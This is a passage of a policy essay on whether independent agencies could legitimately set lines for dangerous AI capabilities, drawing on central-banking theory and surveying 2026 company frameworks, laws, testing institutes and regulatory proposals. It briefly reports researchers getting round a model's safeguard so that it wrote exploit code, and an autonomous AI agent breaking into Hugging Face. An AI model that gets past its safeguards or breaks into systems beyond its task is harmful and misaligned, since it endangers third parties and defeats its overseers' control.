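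The SEC has two jobs that call for different degrees of independence. For most of its history, it mainly made companies disclose their finances and took action against those that didn't. Its mandate was so loose that it extended the criminal law to insider trading decades after Congress had made financial fraud a crime. Tucker's first precept would forbid such an extension. Enforcing disclosure posed no serious commitment problem, so it mattered little that Congress reviewed the SEC's budget every year and that the chair customarily resigned when a new president took office. Since 2008, however, the SEC has also had to help keep the financial system stable, for example by setting rules on collateral. Politicians enjoying a market boom have good reason to want those rules relaxed. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz ask whether the United States should separate the two jobs, as Britain did in 2012.

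The CFPB had far more independence than its task justified. Americans disagree sharply about consumer protection, neither the policy nor the tools had settled, and Congress had no clear standard for judging the results. Yet only the Federal Reserve had similar control over its own budget. Tucker adds that the CFPB's single director had too much power. Having a single director also gave the agency little protection from politics. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as acting head, and policy changed sharply. A committee with staggered terms would have been harder to redirect so quickly.

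None of the three agencies meets every condition. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz accept the Federal Reserve's failures to meet some conditions because its commitment problem is so serious, but similar failures lead them to question the CFPB's independence. They weigh the conditions against each other, although the list includes no weights.

### Other grounds for legitimacy

Paul Samuelson's only condition was that elected politicians could reverse the officials' decisions. He was one of 50 witnesses before a congressional subcommittee that examined the Federal Reserve in early 1964. The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *The Federal Reserve System After Fifty Years* (1964) records that the subcommittee's Democrats then proposed that the chair's term match the president's, that Congress vote on the Federal Reserve's expenses, and that the president publish guidelines for the growth of the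 money supply. The Federal Reserve could depart from the guidelines if it filed its reasons, so this requirement was weaker than Samuelson's condition.

Tucker is closer to Samuelson than he seems. He accepts that a legislature may repeal the mandate, and he allows overrides if politicians use them openly. What he can't allow is easy reversal of individual decisions, which would bring the commitment problem back. (The political theorist Leah Downey wants legislatures to exercise control repeatedly, rather than delegate once and step back.)

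Van 't Klooster rejects Samuelson's principle but keeps the presumption behind it, that elected governments should make economic policy unless there is a good argument for having somebody else do it. Elections give a government the right to act when citizens disagree about morality, parties bring it information from many sides, and the need for votes makes it consider people's interests. An argument for delegation has to outweigh these advantages.

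He proposes weighing the control a government loses against the improvement in policy it gains. The loss depends on which policies the government can no longer pursue and which of those it would have wanted, so it is small if the officials would do roughly what the government would have done. The gain depends on what good decisions would look like and why these officials should be more likely to make them. Greater openness counts as an improvement even if the results are the same. There is no formula for the weighing. An elected government has to do it and defend the answer to voters.

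Legitimacy depends on what the officials do, so it can change even when the law doesn't. Before 2008, the European Central Bank mostly set short-term interest rates to keep prices stable, and defenders of its independence could plausibly say that governments lost little. In the crisis that followed, it bought €185 billion of bonds from five struggling countries and wrote to heads of government with advice on labour market reform. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds to bring down long-term interest rates. The corporate bonds it bought included some from the airline Ryanair and the luxury goods company LVMH. A government might well have chosen to support different countries or companies, and central bankers have no special skill in choosing them. Van 't Klooster concludes that independence in its existing form is no longer justifiable.

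This explains better than a checklist why a body can lose its legitimacy. But it gives a lot of responsibility to the delegating government, which may have delegated to avoid blame. It also offers little guidance on how officials should behave between reviews, which is where Tucker's precepts are most useful.

In his work on European regulation in the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone based an independent agency's legitimacy on its procedures and results. An elected legislature must create the agency and define its powers, elected politicians must appoint its heads, and the agency must follow formal rules, give reasons for its decisions and answer to the courts. Its results must show that it acts consistently, solves problems competently and protects people who are too scattered to organise. Majone applied these conditions only to policies that could make everybody better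 off, and left redistribution to elected majorities.

The legal scholar Edward Stiglitz argues in *Delegating for Trust* that Congress may delegate because administrative procedures make an agency's decisions more credibly rational and open than Congress's own. If so, an agency's procedures could justify its power even if it has no promise to keep. Procedure and results have not ended the arguments about such bodies, however. Thatcher (2022) notes in *Reversing delegation* that elected officials have challenged their legitimacy and sometimes tried to take powers back. That may only show that politicians want the powers, but an agency that relies on its results to justify its power has a weak defence when those results turn bad.

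The philosopher Philip Pettit puts the most weight on citizens' ability to contest what public bodies do. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, and that elections alone can't guarantee this. Public bodies must also base their decisions on reasons citizens can dispute, and citizens need a channel for their objections and an impartial forum to hear them. Being elected is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these conditions.

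Appeals work best when a decision affects identifiable people. A company can appeal against a fine, but it is hard to imagine someone who lost a job in a recession bringing a case against the interest rate set the year before. Similarly, an AI developer could easily challenge a capability line as too strict, while the people endangered by a loose one might not know about the danger until it was too late. Appeals can also move power to another unelected body. Tucker complains that Britain's competition appeal tribunal has come to shape policy as well as check it, and that because its members are judges, they never explain that policy to Parliament.

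### Does a body need all of these conditions?

Van 't Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40 separate conditions in Tucker's list, depending on how one treats the sub-clauses. The publisher's description of the book calls them "necessary conditions", which would mean that failing any one makes a body illegitimate. Van 't Klooster finds this implausible, because it would make central bank independence impermissible in a country that held its officials in low esteem, or where the central bank could impose ruinous fines.

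The way Tucker built the list supports this objection. He added a condition to answer each worry about unelected power. If the conditions work, a body that meets them all answers every worry. But a body that misses one may still be legitimate, because the worry behind that condition may be minor in its case or have another remedy. Wallach reads the list more loosely, as best practice for legislators who are going to delegate anyway.

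Some of the conditions depend on each other so closely that a body can't drop one and keep the rest. If the goal is vague, legislators can't check progress towards it, officials can't earn a reputation for achieving it, and nobody can tell whether the promise has been kept. But a legislature could drop a ban on ruinous fines without weakening the other conditions.

The most contestable condition is that there must be a commitment problem. The regulation scholar Frank Vibert lists other reasons people give for independent agencies, such as providing the public with more trustworthy information and countering bias in democratic politics. Tucker can include some of these cases by defining commitment broadly. He says courts are independent because society wants to commit itself to fair judgement, and van 't Klooster notes that Tucker even counts cases where a government is merely likely to change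 its mind about the public interest. But almost every government is likely to do that, so the broader the definition, the fewer tasks the criterion excludes. This matters for AI because part of the problem is that countries are racing each other, rather than that governments break their promises.

It is hard to find a real body that meets the whole list. According to Wallach, Tucker admits that legislatures almost never specify the goal clearly enough. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, observes that no agency has all the features that protect a body from politicians. The Bank of England comes close on interest rates, but it chooses for itself how to weigh inflation against jobs. Van 't Klooster doubts that any central bank can satisfy the fifth criterion, and the philosopher Peter Dietsch shares this doubt because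 of how monetary policy affects the distribution of wealth. Politicians could write more precise instructions, but they would have to update them so often that it would defeat the purpose of independence.

Tucker, a former central banker, may have drawn these conditions from how central banks already work. Van 't Klooster sees his book as a systematic statement of views that central bankers already held. Inflation also fits the conditions unusually well, since the target is a number and officials can compare it with new figures every month. Central banks also have an argument for independence that other agencies can't use, because surprise inflation works like a tax. A president who controlled the money supply could in effect raise taxes without asking the legislature.

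But Tucker also uses the list against central banks. Bank supervisors insist on their independence while refusing to publish what they know about each bank's health, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. Legislators can also use general criteria to decide which other kinds of agency should be independent. The French Senate complained that there were far too many independent agencies, and France then passed a framework law with its own criteria. Tucker recalls that five or six agencies lost their independence as a result.

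Financial stability has no monthly figure by which to judge officials, so Tucker would have politicians approve how severe a shock the system must be able to survive while still providing its core services, and then hold officials to that standard. A body drawing lines for dangerous AI capabilities would also be trying to prevent rare disasters, so its task would be more like maintaining financial stability than setting interest rates.

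## Who draws the lines for dangerous AI capabilities now, and who might?

No independent agency yet draws the lines for dangerous AI capabilities. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems draw most of them. Legislatures set cruder limits based on size, and government institutes test systems but do not rule on them. During 2026, company heads, officials and legislators proposed several new bodies, which differ most in where their authority would come from.

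### Lines that companies write for themselves

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets its lines for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

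Crossing the highest line therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's rules allow this if the company's leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. But companies sometimes hold back even when this hurts their business. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that, at the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

Anthropic has two lines for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These findings could both be right, since a model can help capable groups a good deal without helping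 them make anything new. But employees of Anthropic, which sells the model, decided how much help was too much.

In central banking terms, a developer has both goal independence and instrument independence. It chooses how much risk to accept, sets the line, tests its own system and decides how to act on the results. No legislature delegated these powers to it. A company needs no mandate to withhold its own product, but releasing one can endanger people who never agreed to the risk and have no say in where the line goes.

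### Lines that legislatures draw

Legislatures have mostly avoided judging directly what AI models can do, preferring figures that officials can look up, such as how much computing a developer used or how much money it earns. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.02 × 10²⁵, calculations, just over the threshold.

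Before training a model, developers can calculate how much computing it will take, but they can't be sure how well the model will hack. Computing is only a proxy for danger, however. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

Article 51 deals with this by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold by delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted by EU law. The change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, objects, and either can revoke the power. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

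This is the clearest existing case of a legislature delegating a line for AI, but the Commission's discretion is limited. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission's task is to keep the figure up to date with the technology, not to decide how much danger Europeans should accept. A model that crosses the line isn't banned, but its developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the developer falls short, the Commission can require it to withdraw the model and can fine it if it refuses.

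California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but they choose those thresholds themselves. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. California's legislators therefore kept the power to change the law's cutoffs, a power the EU's legislators gave to the Commission, although California's cutoffs only determine which developers must set their own thresholds.

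### Institutes that test but do not rule

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced systems and research their risks. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither can forbid the release of a model. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, companies give outside testers access to models at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

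Testers who depend on permission can lose it because a government intervenes or because a company changes its mind. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to withhold their models from the British institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Coates, in *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*, the US government reportedly reversed its position after a British minister lobbied it. CAISI has also been disrupted. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the agency had no permanent head after its director left.

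Companies have also begun giving private testers inside access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives four outside organisations a narrower role, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It said the assessors are there to give people "a clearer view" of how labs manage risks, which falls short of the power to stop a release.

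### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government showed in June that it could stop a release without having a line for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department used export controls, which officials had designed for physical goods, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the order to 12 June.

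Amazon researchers prompted the order by getting round one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Anthropic said they had simply asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The model found the flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that weaker models from its rivals could do the same, but it disabled both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

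This was largely acceptable by Paul Samuelson's standard, because a cabinet secretary made the decision and answered to an elected president who could have reversed it. But elected control alone doesn't solve the problem of who should draw these lines. The decision seriously conflicted with two of Paul Tucker's precepts, which he wrote for independent agencies but which address concerns about any official with wide discretion. Nobody had published principles that would have let Anthropic know what to expect or ensured that the government treated Anthropic's rivals the same way. Officials had also used a power for a purpose other than the one Congress granted it for. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

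### Proposals that rely on the government

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his proposal the day before the order, so it was not a response to the restrictions. He wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would have their models tested for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to the agency. The Decoder lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Qualified outside organisations would do the testing, and the agency could act on the results by blocking a model or pulling it from the market.

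This is delegation in the ordinary sense, with Congress as the source of authority, but it would not necessarily produce an independent agency. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, has a single administrator whom the president appoints, and relies on Congress for its budget. A close copy of it would fail at least one of Tucker's tests of independence and lack the voting committee he recommends.

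OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. Altman then argued for an international forum led by the United States, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear programmes. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply would risk losing access to frontier models and markets.

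On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body partway between a government agency and a private association, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and nearly all of them must belong to it. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its authority to do so depends on a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

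In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that industry should provide most of the money for an AI version, since it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wants most board members to be independent and the body to start work before the end of the year. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown.

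Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the body decided, it would be setting the extent of its own power. Congress would be a more natural choice, but it would then have to write a mandate, which the voluntary phase postpones.

Another problem with his definition of a frontier model, which the EU's law shares, is that it measures how advanced a model is compared with others. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, count any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier, and exempt the rest, which limits the burden on small companies. It would update the benchmarks regularly as AI improved. Suppose a model can help somebody make a biological weapon this year, and next year ten models are far better at everything. The older model might then fall below the frontier while being just as dangerous as before. A threshold based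 on risk would have to stay the same as AI improved, unless defences had improved too.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, with AI companies and Wall Street firms helping to set the standards. The SEC seems an odd choice to supervise biological weapons tests, but the likely reason is that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies (Fortune, 2026). That authority concerns the securities business, however. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and even listing their shares wouldn't turn their models into securities, so Congress would probably have had to pass a new law. The report left the plan's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role unclear.

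### A private authority and a voluntary accord

Neither plan got that far. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

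Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies had not said how it would enforce them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They were still discussing whether it should test models itself or only write standards, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026, *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*). One person they approached about running it was Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser who had told the Financial Times that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

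The authority would resemble FINRA but have no equivalent of the SEC behind it, and that difference matters more than the similarities. Without a law behind it, the authority could bind only companies that agreed to join, and perhaps only while they remained members. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, said of voluntary schemes in general that the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate.

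On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities, have an internal team verify its controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, points out that the accord's 308-word text uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

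The accord also accepts that its measures may eventually belong in law. AI Central suspects that the signatories hope to write the rules before their smaller competitors have to follow them. Legislators often adopt industry standards for respectable reasons too, since the industry knows the subject. Either way, a line that companies draw privately can later become law, and by then Congress may find it easier to approve their line than to work out its own.

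### October to December 2026

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton told an interviewer Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". His group, however, only advises the president. Its charter covers standards for advanced AI models and a possible legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton, who used to chair the SEC, has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage risk.

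The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a party eager to act on AI but undecided about how. Three proposals show how widely legislators differ on what to delegate:

- The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.
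- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make AI companies worth $1 billion or more get Congress's own approval to operate. A new authority, funded by charter fees, would license smaller companies, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this was still a framework, which she had not introduced as a bill.

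The kill switch bill shows how hard it is to draft such a power. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

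None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Governments abroad have relied on promises too. In November, six countries, including Canada and France, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

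The table sets out where each of these arrangements gets its power, or would get it, and whom it could bind.

| Body or proposal | Who gave it power? | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| **In place** | | |
| Companies' own frameworks | Nobody; the companies wrote them | Only the company, which can rewrite them |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | The EU's legislature | Yes, developers that supply models in the EU |
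| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | Yes, but developers choose their own thresholds |
| British and American testing institutes | Their governments | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | No |
| US Commerce Department, as in June 2026 | Congress, through export control law | Yes |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | No, it advises him |
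| Paris call | The countries and companies that signed | No clear means of enforcement |
| **Proposed** | | |
| Amodei's federal agency | Congress | Yes, it could block or withdraw a model |
| Altman's international forum | The governments that joined | Indirectly, by limiting access to models and markets |
| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government, which would oversee it | Not at first; later, if its tests became compulsory |
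| The plan Bessent helped develop | The SEC, probably under a new law | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | At most the companies that join |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Yes, large developers would owe audits and reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress | Yes, Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress | Yes, companies would need a charter to operate |

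## Must the public already agree on the goal?

Most proposals for an AI regulator assume that the public wants somebody to hold dangerous systems back. Under Paul Tucker's second criterion, which aims to stop one party from locking in its own policy, the public must agree on this goal and still agree after the next election. An independent agency may pursue only a goal that society has already settled. Tucker (2020) writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that if central bank independence is a way of making a commitment, the commitment has to be to "the people's purposes", as the elected legislature has set them out.

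Preferences are settled when the public agrees on a goal and on roughly what to give up for it, and that agreement lasts through changes of government. Most of the difficulty is in agreeing on what to give up.

### Why appointments become the real fight

Suppose a legislature can't decide whether a new agency should put safety or growth first, so it writes both into the law without ranking them. The head of the agency then decides which comes first. Both parties will fight over that appointment, and they will fight harder if the term is secure, because the appointee may outlast the government that chose them. The losing side will see each decision as the other party's policy, often correctly.

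The Securities and Exchange Commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, but the law does not rank these duties. In his 2018 lecture slides, Tucker noted that the Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital, in the hope of reviving the economy. The chair could do so without any change in the law.

Tucker's remedy is a specific objective, which leaves a new appointee less to change. At a well-designed agency, he says, "personnel is NOT policy". But this works only if both parties can accept the objective. Otherwise each government will rewrite it. Tucker said at Chatham House that British governments had started to change the objectives of Ofgem, the energy regulator, quite often, which undermined the point of delegating to it.

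### Agreeing on the end but not on the price

Tucker's usual example of an unsettled goal is environmental policy. He contrasts it with financial stability because, as he observes in The Regulatory Review, nobody seriously calls for more financial crises.

The contrast is less clean than it looks. Hardly anybody calls for dirtier air either. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on air pollutants that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and few voters would object to that aim. They disagree about what to give up for it, such as cheap electricity or jobs in coal mining. (In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, in 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not even consider costs when it sets these limits.)

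Bankers dislike financial crises too, but they argue with regulators about how much lending and profit to sacrifice to prevent one. In *The institutional form of independent central banks*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026) describes financial firms that think regulation has gone too far and some critics who think central banks are too close to finance. Tucker is therefore comparing a field where people agree on the goal with one where they disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. His example works better for climate change, where some Americans reject the goal as well.

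Still, people can agree more easily on the sacrifices needed for low inflation than on those needed to cut pollution. Alistair Darling, the Treasury minister who opened the 1997 debate on Bank of England independence, told Parliament that in the long term a country can't have high employment without low inflation. If so, the harm from keeping inflation low is mostly temporary, although it can be severe for somebody who loses a job. A pollution rule can close a mine for good, and the miners know in advance that they will be harmed.

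The same goal can also lose support when different people get a say in what to sacrifice for it. Governments used to keep the value of money stable by tying it to gold. Tucker thinks this stopped being viable once everybody could vote, because the tie to gold caused such large swings in jobs and output.

Almost everybody wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much to give up for it. Suppose 90 of 100 voters want a regulator to prevent AI disasters. Thirty of them would accept no delay to new medicines in return, 30 would accept a delay of one year, and 30 would accept five years. A body told only to prevent disasters could impose any of these delays and claim the support of all 90 voters, even though it would be choosing among three groups that disagree.

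Four tests would help a legislature tell whether a preference is settled:

- It is stable over time. Support that appears in the month after a disaster may not last.
- The parties share it. A majority that comes almost entirely from one party's voters will probably lose its policy when that party loses power.
- It has survived a change of government. The best evidence is a party that inherits a policy from its opponents, could drop it, and doesn't.
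- People still hold it when they have the costs in view. A poll that asks only whether people want AI to be safe measures support for the end and nothing else.

Britain's inflation target had passed the third test before the Bank of England became independent. The Conservatives introduced a target in 1992, and Labour kept one when it took office in 1997. A new goal can't pass this test, which is the best argument against Tucker's condition.

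### Can delegation create the agreement?

The argument is that agreement often comes after delegation. A body starts work amid controversy, and its opponents come to accept it as people see what it does. Bailey finds a version of this in the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu, who thought nobody could invent an institution and expect it to command authority, because its legitimacy had to grow over time. If that is right, Tucker requires agreement before delegation, though only a working institution can produce it.

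The Bank of England seems to be an example. When Labour announced the Bank's independence in May 1997, the Conservatives were split. The Independent reported that Norman Lamont, a former chancellor, thought the move "thoroughly to be welcomed", while Michael Howard, who was running for the party leadership, deplored it. By the main Commons debate that November, the party officially opposed it. According to Hansard's *Bank of England Bill*, the shadow chancellor, Peter Lilley, argued that interest rates affect people's jobs, savings and debts, so whoever sets them must answer to voters through Parliament. "Someone must carry the can," he said, and it should be the Chancellor. But he refused to promise that a Conservative government would repeal the law.

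Opposition faded within three years. Hansard (1999) records a minister quoting the Treasury Committee's finding that events had "vindicated" the transfer so far. The Conservatives announced a review of their position, and in February 2000 their new shadow chancellor, Michael Portillo, ended their opposition, according to BBC News' *Portillo signals tax rethink* (2000). A member of the party's commission on the Bank recalls in Times Higher Education's *Don's diary* that Portillo announced its conclusions before one of the commissioners decided to rewrite the report. Two years later Howard, by then shadow chancellor, said that Labour's Gordon Brown deserved "great credit" for the decision, according to BBC News' *Howard hails Brown's bank move* (2002).

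Not every Conservative agreed. Barnett's *Tories debate the Bank of England* describes a later article in which Andrew Lilico urged the next Conservative government to return control of interest rates to the Chancellor. The Conservatives held office from 2010 to 2024 and did not do so.

Delegation clearly helped to create agreement here about who should set interest rates, but the parties already agreed on the goal of low inflation. Lilley called the Conservatives lifelong "enemies of inflation" and boasted that the last Conservative chancellor had hit his target of 2.5%, the same figure that Labour then gave the Bank. Even the new arrangement had some support across parties. Hansard (1997) records a Labour member pointing out that an earlier select committee with a Conservative majority had backed the model, with all but one of its Labour members in favour.

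There was less agreement on how many jobs to risk in order to meet the inflation target. Kenneth Clarke, who had been chancellor until the election, asked in the November debate why the law should always put the target first, even when a shock meant that hitting it would damage jobs. Darling replied that the Bank would have to take the government's policy on growth and employment into account. Parliament let the Bank decide how much weight to give growth and employment, the same choice it faced after the Brexit vote. Unemployment was falling in the first years of independence, so few people had reason to press Clarke's question.

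The Federal Reserve after 1979 is a harder test, because its measures against inflation raised unemployment, which Congress had tried to rule out. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 set goals of 4% unemployment and 3% inflation for 1983, with the proviso that measures against inflation should not impede the unemployment goal. In October 1979, with inflation above 12%, the Federal Reserve under its new chair, Paul Volcker, began to restrict money growth far more tightly. Short-term interest rates rose to about 19% in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982. Farmers drove tractors to the Federal Reserve's headquarters in protest, and members of Congress introduced bills to force rates down. In 1983 inflation averaged about 3%, close to the Act's goal, but unemployment was still above 9%.

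That year President Reagan, a Republican, reappointed Volcker, whom a Democratic president had chosen, and the Senate confirmed him by 84 votes to 16. This suggests that a body can sometimes win acceptance for causing hardship that nobody agreed to beforehand, but there are two reasons not to rely on that. First, if inflation had stayed high, the same officials would have put millions of people out of work without achieving their goal, and Congress might well have taken over. Approval after a risky policy succeeds doesn't give officials the right to take the risk. Second, Americans could see prices rising more slowly in the shops, while a body that prevents an AI disaster would have no comparable success to show them.

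Neither case shows delegation creating agreement on a goal. So it seems reasonable to require that agreement before delegating, and to be more flexible about how much to give up for the goal, as long as elected politicians approve at least a rough answer and review it regularly.

### What people have agreed about AI

American polls from 2025 show broad agreement that AI needs rules. In a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 adults that spring for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% chose the alternative, developing AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

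This is better evidence than most polls offer, because the question included a trade-off. But "more slowly" is vague. Respondents didn't have to say whether they would accept a delay of a month or a decade, or whether they would still want the rules if a Chinese company took the lead. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about privacy would have given the same answer as someone who feared engineered pandemics.

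Attitudes have also moved. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In Pew's 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said so. This convergence is a good sign for agreement on the goal, but Democratic opinion moved 20 points in four years, so it is hard to call settled. Both 2025 polls also came before the AI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed people's minds again.

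American AI policy has already failed to survive a change of government. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Experts agree on the end and disagree about the price too. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Their ratings ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The averages for some of the statements were:

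| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
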